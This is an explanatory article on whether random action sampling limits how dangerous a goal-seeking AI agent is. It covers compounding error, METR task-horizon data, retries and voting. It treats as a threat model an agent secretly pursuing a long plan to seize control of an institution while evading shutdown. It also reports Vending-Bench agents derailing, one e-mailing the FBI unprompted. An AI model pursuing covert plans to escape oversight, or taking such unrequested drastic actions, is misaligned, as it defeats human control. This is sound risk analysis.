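# Whether random action selection limits the danger of an optimizing agent

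## What it means for an agent to choose at random

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Chess programs, delivery robots and people are all agents. Many artificial agents pick their actions partly by chance, so the same agent can act differently in the same situation. Agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually work this way.

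Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents that competently pursue a goal over a long time and past obstacles. Some writers infer that an agent whose choices are partly random is less dangerous because it cannot do this, or cannot do it well. But "random" covers several quite different things. An agent that occasionally does something senseless poses a different risk from one that tosses a coin between two good plans and then carries out the chosen one.

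### Policies and expected utility

Here, an agent has a goal if it favors some outcomes over others. Utility is a number that measures how much better one outcome is than another. A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action, given what it has observed so far. Under a deterministic policy, the same observations always lead to the same action. A stochastic policy gives each available action a probability, and the agent draws one according to those probabilities.

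Randomness in an agent's choices is separate from randomness in the world. Suppose the motorway takes a courier 20 minutes four times in five, and 70 minutes when there is a jam. The back road always takes 35. The motorway averages 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 70 = 30 minutes. This is an expected-utility calculation, which values an option by averaging the utility of its possible outcomes, here minutes saved, weighted by their probabilities. A courier who cares only about the average travel time should take the motorway every day, which is a deterministic policy even though the travel time is random.

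A second courier takes the motorway with probability 0.9 and the back road with probability 0.1. This policy is stochastic and averages 30.5 minutes. The lost half-minute is the probability of the worse choice multiplied by how much worse it is, and the second factor is easy to overlook.

### Softmax sampling and uniform slips

Two simple models of a noisy agent come up again and again. In softmax sampling, the probability of an action rises with its value:

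probability of an action = exp(value / temperature) / (the sum of exp(value / temperature) over all actions)

The temperature controls how far the choice spreads from the highest-scoring option to lower-scoring ones. Close to zero, the agent almost always takes the highest-scoring action, and at a very high temperature it picks almost evenly. At temperature 1, for example, an action worth two units less than another turns up about 14% as often (Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation*). The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 1,000 to every score doesn't change them (lecture slides *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms*, 2023).

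In a uniform slip, the agent usually takes the best action, but with a small fixed probability it picks at random from all its available actions. The philosopher Simon Goldstein describes such an agent in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*. It maximizes expected utility 95% of the time and chooses at random the other 5%.

Here is how the two models treat four actions worth 10, 9, 8 and 0:

| Value of the action | Softmax, temperature 1 | Uniform slip, 5% |
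|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.5% | 96.25% |
| 9 | 24.5% | 1.25% |
| 8 | 9.0% | 1.25% |
| 0 | 0.003% | 1.25% |

The softmax agent fails to take the best action a third of the time, and the slipping agent less than 4% of the time. Yet the slipping agent takes the worst action about 400 times as often. If that action is fatal to the plan, the slipping agent's plan is more likely to fail, even though that agent looks more reliable. The softmax agent's protection depends on its estimating the actions' values correctly, however. If it wrongly rates the fatal action at 9, it takes that action about one time in five.

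### How a language-model agent draws its actions

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a model's text becomes an action. The model reads its context, which includes the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier steps. It then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The softmax formula turns those scores into probabilities, and software called the decoder uses them to draw one token, which it appends to the context. This cycle repeats until the output is complete. The surrounding program then reads the output as an action, such as a database query or a refund, carries it out, and feeds the result back to the model.

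The running example is a customer-support agent that can look up the order, escalate the case, ask a question or deny the request. These options score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 respectively. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. At temperature 0.5, the lookup rises to 87% and the denial falls to 0.1%; at temperature 2, they are 45% and 8%. A decoder may also give the least likely tokens no chance of being chosen, by sampling only from a set number of the most likely tokens (top-k sampling) or from the smallest group whose probabilities reach a set total (top-p sampling).

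The example treats each action as a single token. Real action names span several tokens, and two runs diverge at the first token that differs. The difference in the text can be tiny. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's cases, a database query selects customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another.

This looks like the softmax sampling described above, but the numbers in the formula measure how likely a piece of text is to come next, not how valuable an action is. Goldstein argues that picking the most likely description of an action is a structurally different task from picking the action with the highest expected value. The essay *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* makes a similar point with chess, where a model trained to imitate text gets the same reward whether its moves win or lose.

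That is true of next-token training by itself. Developers then train their models on human preferences and on success at tasks, which pushes the scores toward actions that work. In a well-trained agent, the scores may closely match how well actions work, but the sampling rule doesn't ensure this. Very bad actions are rare for the softmax agent in the table because they are bad, but for a language-model agent they are rare only if training has made them improbable as text.

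### Why outputs vary even at temperature zero

The softmax formula is undefined at temperature zero because it divides by the temperature. At that setting, software usually picks the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. The same prompt should then always give the same answer, but in practice it often does not. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

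The cause is that computers round as they add, so the total of a long list of numbers depends very slightly on the order of the additions. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes that order, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. When the lab rewrote the operations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test, the fix increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

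Rounding can change the choice only where the top two tokens nearly tie. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has probability 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured the effect by running a small Qwen model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, always where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. They add that the disturbance is not strictly noise, because the arithmetic follows one of a few fixed paths.

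Even a rate of 0.19% per step can affect many answers, because one changed token alters the context for all the tokens after it. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers in the baseline differed somewhere between the two conditions. Tokens with nearly equal scores can also have very different consequences, such as "eggs" and "butter" in a cake recipe.

Rounding also affects agents that sample on purpose. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that it shifts the token probabilities, so at higher temperatures it adds variation beyond the deliberate sampling. Hydari and Iqbal list sources of variation outside the model: live databases, changing web pages, tools that time out and providers that update a model. Greedy decoding doesn't remove the variation these cause.

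Deliberate sampling can be repeatable. The decoder's "random" numbers come from an algorithm, so the same seed, model, context and arithmetic produce the same draws. A stochastic agent can therefore be repeatable in a laboratory, even though a greedy one can vary in use.

### Randomness within a run and between runs

An agent can randomize within a run, by drawing afresh at each step, or between runs, by following different plans on separate attempts at the same task. Suppose two hikers can reach a hut by either of two trails, each ten stages long. One tosses a coin at the start and keeps to the chosen trail. The other tosses a coin at every stage to decide which trail to be on. Over many trips, both hikers are on each trail about half the time at any given stage. But the first hiker always walks a whole trail, while the second does so only 2 × (1/2)^10 of the time, or once in 512 trips on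 average. Whether an agent can follow a plan therefore depends on how its draws are linked across steps as well as on the odds at each step.

In a language-model agent, successive random choices are partly dependent on each other. The decoder samples every token, but each token stays in the context and influences later ones, so an early random choice can lead the agent to follow a particular plan. Goldstein makes a related distinction between asking a model questions in separate sessions and asking them in one conversation, where its earlier answers can help keep later ones consistent.

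Yagubyan (2026) measured the variation between runs in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, both well behind today's best, each did 19 office-style tasks ten times at temperature 1. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. The sequence of tools was fairly stable, with an average similarity between runs of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The details passed to the tools, such as search terms and message texts, were less similar, at 0.69. Runs were correct 90.2% of the time where the tool sequence was stable and 61.2% where it was not. Variation in the details did not predict failure.

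Yagubyan also found that 60% of first divergences came in the first two steps. This is consistent with an early draw fixing the plan, but it is weak evidence, because even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls and so left few later steps in which to diverge. Repeating the same tool sequence on one task also does not show that an agent has a consistent strategy. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that some systems reliably repeat themselves on a single task but approach different tasks in quite different ways.

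### Absorbing and recoverable errors

How much a random mistake matters depends on what the agent can do afterwards. For example, a carpenter has one board and needs a shelf of an exact length. If the carpenter cuts the board too long, the error is recoverable because a second cut can fix it. Cutting it too short is an absorbing error, meaning that nothing the carpenter does later can prevent failure.

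Whether an error is recoverable depends on the situation as well as the act. Cutting a board too short is recoverable if there is a spare board in the workshop. For a software agent, looking up the wrong order is usually recoverable, but e-mailing the wrong person may not be. An absorbing error, one the agent can't recover from, only prevents the agent from reaching its goal, so a failed run can still do damage along the way.

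### The claim and the replies to it

The claim that randomness makes a goal-seeking agent less dangerous takes three forms, and one can be true while another is false. The first is that each step of a long plan carries some chance of a mistake, and these mistakes accumulate until the plan fails. The second is that an agent whose preferences change from one moment to the next may be open to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with a sure loss. Goldstein suggests that people could use such trades to strip a dangerous system of its resources. The third is that if an agent's failures differ from run to run, they push in different directions and so serve no goal.

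Critics have three replies. The first is that coherence theorems are compatible with choosing at random. These theorems are said to show that an agent is liable to choose strategies worse than others it had available if it can't be represented as maximizing expected utility. The second is that feedback and retries correct random errors. The third is that an agent can be highly capable without being deterministic.

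## How random errors compound over a long plan

Suppose a plan has n steps, and at each step the agent has a probability e of making an absorbing error. If e is the same at every step and does not depend on what happened earlier, the agent completes the plan with probability

(1 − e)^n

because it has to survive the first step, then the second, and so on to the last. The claim that mistakes accumulate until the plan fails rests on how fast this number shrinks. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right sounds competent, but it finishes a 100-step plan only 37% of the time. It finishes a 1,000-step plan about once in 23,000 attempts. Seizing control of a large institution would presumably take many more steps than that, so on this argument an agent with even a small rate of random error could not do it.

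| Chance of a fatal error per step (e) | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | almost never | 7 steps |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The length in the last column is about 0.69 / e, so cutting e tenfold allows a plan ten times as long. A plan must be much shorter to succeed more reliably. An agent with an e of 1% completes a 69-step plan half the time, but if it has to succeed 99% of the time, its plan can have only one step.

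The e in this formula is the chance that the agent takes an action that ends the plan at a given step, not the chance that it takes any action other than its best. If only the action worth 0 ends the plan, e is 0.003% for the softmax agent in the earlier table and 1.25% for the slipping agent. The softmax agent therefore completes half of its plans when they are about 23,000 steps long. The slipping agent completes half only when they are 55 steps long, although it takes its best action far more often.

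### LeCun's argument about language models

The best-known version of this argument comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. He presented it in March 2023 at a New York University debate on whether language models need sensory grounding. It concerns autoregressive models, which generate each token from the tokens before it. LeCun let e be the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls as n grows, and LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this. He repeated the argument in a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman and acknowledged that it assumes errors are independent across tokens.

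The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't determine the size of e. To get a 5,000-token answer right half the time, a model needs an e below 0.014% per token. Language models now regularly write correct programs of that length, so either fatal tokens are very rare or the model can recover from most bad ones. Both are plausible, since many tokens in a sentence are nearly forced by the ones before, and many different texts can count as a correct answer.

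LeCun's argument also covers errors in general, of which chance is only one source. A model that misinterprets a question will go wrong under greedy decoding too, probably every time. Sampling accounts only for the part of e that comes from drawing a worse token than the top one.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

Testing the formula requires results on tasks of many lengths. The best-known collection comes from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI agents. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and estimated how long each takes a skilled person. For each agent, they fitted a curve of its chance of success against the logarithm of human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures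 task difficulty rather than how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The best agent in that first study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and the horizon of leading agents had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, along with a warning that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Naam's critical essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) puts that model's 80% horizon at 4 hours.

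The data are weakest for the longest tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the human times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that uncertainty about human times changes the horizons' doubling time by less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities METR tracks are also getting harder to measure.

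### Whether agents have a half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) noted that METR's results looked like compounding error. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. This is the (1 − e)^n formula with human minutes as the steps. On this model, the agent's 50% horizon is its half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

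Ord's half-life proposal predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that would be 19 minutes, and the measured figure was 15. Across models, however, Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, rather than the predicted three or so, because agents failed short tasks more often than the formula predicts. People also did better on long tasks than it predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that were an hour and a half long, which implies a success rate of less than 1% at 12 hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%.

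Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted the same data with a Weibull curve, in which the probability of success at length t is exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the scale. The hazard is the chance that a run that has not failed yet will fail at the next moment. It is constant if k is 1, which gives the agent a half-life, and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people.

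The difference is large for tasks far from the 50% horizon:

| k | Success at a tenth of the 50% horizon | At the horizon | At ten times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (half-life) | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 (typical AI agent) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 50% | 20% |

The last column matters most to anyone relying on compounding error as protection. On the revised curve, an agent completes a task ten times as long as its horizon about once in 16 attempts, instead of once in 1,000. Nobody knows which curve to use at high success rates. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's fit about equally well, but the 99% horizon on the Weibull curve is a twentieth as long.

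### Why the curve cannot show what happens during a task

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve of success rate against task length can't establish that agents become less likely to err as they get further into a task. The curve compares different tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on the half of tasks that suit it and 15 minutes on the rest. Its hazard is then constant during each task. It completes 73% of the 15-minute tasks, which would imply less than 1% success on four-hour tasks if all tasks had the same hazard. But it completes 25% of the four-hour tasks, because it still gets through half of those that suit it. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

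Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish the two explanations. If the hazard is constant during a task, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed twice in a row as to succeed once at a task twice as long. If the hazard falls as the task goes on, succeeding twice in a row is less likely, because the agent has to get through the riskier early part twice.

When Zhao applied this test to METR's public records, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older of two data sets, the runs of the five leading models suggested a rising hazard. In the newer one, the result depended on the source of the human completion times. When the analysis included only tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. The test assumes that separate runs of a task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.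 Even a genuine rise could mean either that errors build up during a task or that long tasks are harder for AI than the human time suggests.

Some evidence suggests that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, and the chance of failure per human minute can't be constant from 3 minutes to five hours.

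### How much of the failure is random

A 50% success rate can mean that every task is a coin toss, or that the agent always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others. Only the coin toss is consistent with random slips defeating a capable agent. METR reports that GPT-5 falls between the two. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a half-life and these tasks were all equally hard per minute, all six runs would agree on only 3% to 7% of the tasks, but they agreed on about two-thirds.

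*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an older result that shows the same thing. In a test of customer-service tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on a single try, and 25% of the time on all eight tries. If every task had had the same independent chance of failure on each try, GPT-4o would have succeeded on all eight only 2% of the time. So most of the failures came from particular tasks that the agent could not do reliably, and making it deterministic would not have fixed them.

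Random failure can still matter, even on easy tasks. Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. If it always fails on the same 3%, it gets the other 97% right every time. If instead it has an independent 3% chance of a slip on each question at each try, it gets only about 86% of the questions right on all of five tries. The single-try score is the same in both cases, so a high score doesn't rule out a good deal of random failure in an agent that has to be right every time.

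Data from real work also fit the formula badly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that the company's agents succeeded on their own in 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The formula predicts that doubling the task length would square the success rate, reducing it to 21%, but the agents succeeded in 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

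Naam uses the same data to argue that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. He estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and those at Google only on tasks of about nine minutes. This is a serious objection to reading METR's horizons as a measure of real-world ability. But the OpenAI results are also hard to reconcile with a constant failure rate, under which 80% success at 16 minutes would mean about 8% at three hours. The OpenAI agents are unreliable on short tasks but succeed surprisingly often on long ones, as one would expect if they are better suited to some kinds of work than others.

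### Errors that make further errors likelier

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how errors build up by lengthening a task that requires no planning. A language model was given a dictionary that paired words with whole numbers. At each turn it received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Because the model was given all the facts and instructions it needed, it could fail only in carrying out the steps. Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on, even for models that were almost perfect at the start.

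A longer conversation might be harder to keep track of even if the model has made no mistakes. To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at a later turn. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the model was to make a new one, an effect they call self-conditioning. This makes sense for a system trained to continue text, since text full of arithmetic mistakes is more likely to continue with another mistake than text without any. Larger models were no less prone to it. Models that reason in writing before they answer largely avoided it, and they could also carry out much longer sequences of steps in one turn.

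Self-conditioning means that errors are not independent, but it does not change the (1 − e)^n formula. If every error is absorbing, the first one ends the run, so nothing later can make the result worse. Self-conditioning matters when the first error is recoverable, because the agent may then make more errors before repairing it.

Errors that cluster can also make long plans more likely to succeed. Suppose an agent's risk of a fatal error averages 1% per step. If the errors are independent, it completes 37% of its 100-step plans. Now suppose nine runs in ten are free of error, and in the tenth the agent is confused and has a 10% chance of a fatal error at every step. The average risk per step is still 1%, but the agent completes 90% of its plans.

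Khanal and colleagues found something like these confused runs when they tested ten open-source models on 396 tasks. They call it a meltdown when an agent stops making coherent progress and starts repeating itself, contradicting what it has already seen or inventing the results of its tools. They detected meltdowns from sudden disorder in the agent's choice of tools. The most capable models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%, and the researchers attribute this to those models' more ambitious strategies.

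The same study gives another reason to doubt a fixed risk per minute. In software engineering, agents correctly completed an average of 90% of the work on tasks that take people under five minutes, but only 44% on tasks that take over two hours. In document processing, the average fell only from 74% to 71%. The time a task takes a person can be a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. A document task that is tedious for a person, for example, may take an agent only a few more steps than a short one.

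The remaining assumption is that errors are absorbing, meaning that a run never recovers from one. Kwa and colleagues read failed runs from an older and a newer model and found that the newer one adapted to its mistakes much better, while the older one tended to repeat actions that had already failed. Yagubyan found that variation in the details passed to tools did not predict failure, which suggests that many random differences between runs are harmless. The next section covers how far feedback and retries can correct the harmful ones.

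### What compounding limits, and for how long

The formula works best for a plan that the agent can't check or repair as it goes. Some dangerous plans may be like this. If an agent is working in secret and people would shut it down as soon as they noticed, any slip that gives it away ends the plan, even if the same slip would be trivial in ordinary work. A small, steady chance of exposure at each step then compounds over the length of the plan.

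Compounding errors protect against long plans, but a harmful plan can be short. An agent with an e of 1% completes a ten-step plan 90% of the time. When it fails at a 100-step plan, it completes 41 steps on average before the fatal error, and those steps may themselves do damage.

An agent also has some control over how many steps a plan takes. METR notes that agents often take fewer actions than people do because they can write a piece of code in a single action. Instead of making 1,000 changes one at a time, with a chance of error in each, an agent can write one program that makes them all, and then it only has to get that program right.

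The error rate per step, e, varies between agents and over time, so the limit it sets will change. Sinha and colleagues point out that small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the length of plan an agent can complete. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the plan length an agent can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693, though the gain looks minor on a test of single steps. Some of the improvement doesn't require a better model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that the same model completes longer tasks when it runs inside better surrounding software.

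The failure rate has been falling quickly. On the half-life account, if the horizon doubles every seven months, e halves in the same time. OpenAI's figures for its own research show a similar pace. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. If these failures came from a constant hazard, that hazard fell by nearly half in both groups over the seven months. This trend can continue while agents still sample their actions at random, as long as fatal actions become rarer.

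## How feedback and retries correct random errors

The (1 − e)^n formula covers absorbing errors, the ones that end a run. Many errors are recoverable, and an agent can correct them by steering back toward its goal after a wrong move, checking each step before building on it, or giving up on a failed run and starting again. Any of these methods can make a very noisy agent reliable, but only under conditions that many tasks do not meet.

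### Steering back toward the goal

Suppose a walker stands on a long, straight path, ten steps from a cliff, with a goal in the other direction. Each step goes toward the goal with probability 0.6 and toward the cliff with probability 0.4. If a single wrong step ended the walk, the walker would complete ten steps only 0.6% of the time.

Here a wrong step only costs ground. Let r be the chance that the walker ever ends up one step closer to the cliff than it is now. It can get there immediately, with probability 0.4. Otherwise it first moves one step away, with probability 0.6, and then has to lose two steps, which has probability r × r. Therefore

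r = 0.4 + 0.6 × r²

The equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3. A walker that gains ground on average has some chance of never coming back, so r must be 2/3. To fall off the cliff, the walker has to lose ten steps of ground, and it loses each one with probability 2/3. It therefore falls with probability (2/3)^10, about 1.7%, and escapes with probability of about 98%. This is the gambler's ruin problem, with distance in place of money.

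The risk of falling does not depend on the distance to the goal. A goal a million steps away is as safe to aim for as one a thousand steps away, because nearly all the danger comes at the start, when the walker is near the cliff. Once the walker is 50 steps from the cliff, its chance of ever falling off is about one in 600 million.

The noise slows the walker, which advances an average of only 0.2 steps for each step it takes. It therefore needs about 5,000 steps to cover a distance of 1,000. This delay matters if there is a deadline. The walker arrives about 7% of the time if it is allowed 4,500 steps, and about 90% of the time if it is allowed 5,500.

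| Chance that a step goes the right way | Escapes ruin from 10 steps away | Escapes ruin from 1 step away | Steps needed to cover a distance of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 33% | 4% | about 50,000 |
| 55% | 87% | 18% | about 10,000 |
| 60% | 98% | 33% | about 5,000 |
| 70% | 99.98% | 57% | about 2,500 |

The chance of success is much lower for a walker that goes the right way only half the time. It reaches a goal 1,000 steps away 1% of the time, and a more distant goal even less often. A walker that goes the right way less than half the time has practically no chance of reaching a distant goal.

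Steering therefore requires the agent to know which way the goal is from wherever it has ended up. A navigation system gives a driver this information by recalculating the route after a wrong turn, but if the driver is following a written list of turns, one mistake makes the rest of the list useless.

The agent must also keep choosing well after a mistake. The self-conditioning described earlier, where errors in the record make new ones more likely, is a reason to doubt that it will. Suppose the walker goes the right way 60% of the time after a right step, but only 30% of the time after a wrong one. Then only 43% of its steps go the right way overall, and it drifts toward the cliff. To avoid losing ground on average, this walker would have to go the right way at least 40% of the time after a wrong step.

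### Agents that did not recover

Some agents behaved like this second walker. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. The agent had to find suppliers by e-mail, order goods, stock the machine and set prices. Each job is easy, and the starting money left room for mistakes, since an agent that did nothing could have paid the fee for 250 days.

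Each model had five runs. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its worst run, however, ended with $476 and no sales. Every model had runs that derailed, and these rarely recovered.

The usual trigger was a small mistake in which the agent tried to stock goods on the morning of their expected delivery date, before they had arrived. Backlund and Petersson point out that a person could have fixed this by checking the inventory again later. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed, then e-mailed the FBI to report the continuing $2 fee as a cybercrime. In another, o3-mini began describing its actions instead of carrying them out, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

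Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered in one run after it wrote early on that its business had failed. Hundreds of messages later, it found that a delivery e-mail was dated after its failed attempt to restock, so it tried again and made some sales.

These runs are poor evidence that random errors make agents fail. Chance may have determined which runs went wrong, but very different models misread the delivery date in the same way, which suggests a consistent weakness. A full memory doesn't fully explain the failure to recover either, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before.

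The models in that test are now several generations old. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a later version from Backlund and Petersson's company, GPT-6 Astra ended a simulated year with an average of $15,515 over five runs, plus or minus $1,074. If even one of those runs had ended with nothing, the spread would have been at least three times as wide. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results from September, with the three models averaging between $9,235 and $14,428 from the same $500 start. A final balance doesn't show whether an agent spent weeks confused, but the best agents now either avoid the early disasters or recover from them.

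A different kind of failure appears when an agent has to work out the rules for itself. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2025) tested five language models in three artificial worlds with hidden rules. One was a grid of 100 squares in which five symbols affected the agent's score or energy in ways it had to discover. The rules never changed, and the agent could reset the grid to undo its mistakes and experiment again. People still scored higher than all five models.

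According to Luo and colleagues, one of the two main causes is in-context locking, in which an agent settles on an early pattern and stays with it. When the researchers removed the fixed number of steps, some models improved and others got worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 4 points in two of the worlds, but Qwen3-235b lost more than 6 in the third, possibly because it gave up before testing its ideas.

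They also measured token entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. Entropy mostly fell as the runs went on, so the agents were becoming less random while they were failing. A little more randomness might even help an agent that is stuck on a wrong idea, since the agent would occasionally try something else. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may get stuck less often.

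### Checking each step

Instead of recovering from a wrong step later, an agent can catch it before going on. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and the agent gets each one wrong 10% of the time. Without any checks, it gets all 100 right 0.003% of the time. Now add a perfect checker, which rejects every wrong step and accepts every right one, and allow up to three tries at each step. A step now fails only if all three tries do, which happens once in 1,000. The general formula is

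probability of success = (1 − e^t)^n

where t is the number of tries allowed at each step. With three tries, the agent completes the plan 90% of the time, and with four, 99%. This reliability is cheap. Most steps succeed the first time, so the three-try agent makes about 111 tries in total, instead of 100.

Real checkers miss things. The table shows how often the same agent completes the plan, with three tries per step, if the checker accepts some of the wrong steps:

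| Share of wrong steps the checker misses | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 1% | 81% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| All | 0.003% |

More tries can't make up for a poor checker. If the checker misses one wrong step in ten, even unlimited tries raise the success rate only from 31% to 33%.

An error that the agent notices but can't undo has the same effect as one it never notices. If one wrong try in ten does permanent damage, a perfect checker again leaves the agent with a 31% chance of completing the plan.

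Retries also fail if every try repeats the same mistake. Suppose the agent still gets 10% of tries wrong on average, but one step in 100 is one it always gets wrong, however many times it tries. With a perfect checker and three tries, its chance of completing the plan is 34% instead of 90%.

This is why a model is often poor at checking its own work. If it misunderstood the question, it will probably misunderstand it again when it rereads its answer. Chen and colleagues report that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning unless something outside the model grounds it. A test that a program passes or fails provides that grounding, as does a bank balance.

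### Voting in place of a checker

An agent without a checker can still compare several tries with each other. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a language model answer each step repeatedly until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the right answer wins with probability

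1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where k is the lead required. This is the gambler's ruin problem again. The walker's position is now the right answer's lead, each vote moves it one step, and the vote ends when it is k steps ahead or k steps behind. Meyerson and colleagues treat a single wrong answer as the worst case, since wrong votes that scatter over several answers are easier to beat.

| Lead required (k) | 100 steps, each vote wrong 10% of the time | 1,048,575 steps, each vote wrong 0.1% of the time |
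|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 0.003% | almost never |
| 2 | 29% | 35% |
| 3 | 87% | 99.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need only slightly more votes per step than short ones. The researchers showed this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model even then, and a required lead of three votes, their system made every move correctly. Earlier attempts by single models had failed within a few hundred moves.

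Besides using voting, the researchers started a fresh copy of the model for each move and gave it only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. No copy saw a long record of earlier work, so earlier mistakes could not make later ones more likely.

They also discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because both were signs of confusion. Short answers were wrong about once in 1,000, but those longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about once in ten. Discarding these answers barely changed the overall error rate. It helped mainly by reducing the number of moves on which several votes were wrong together.

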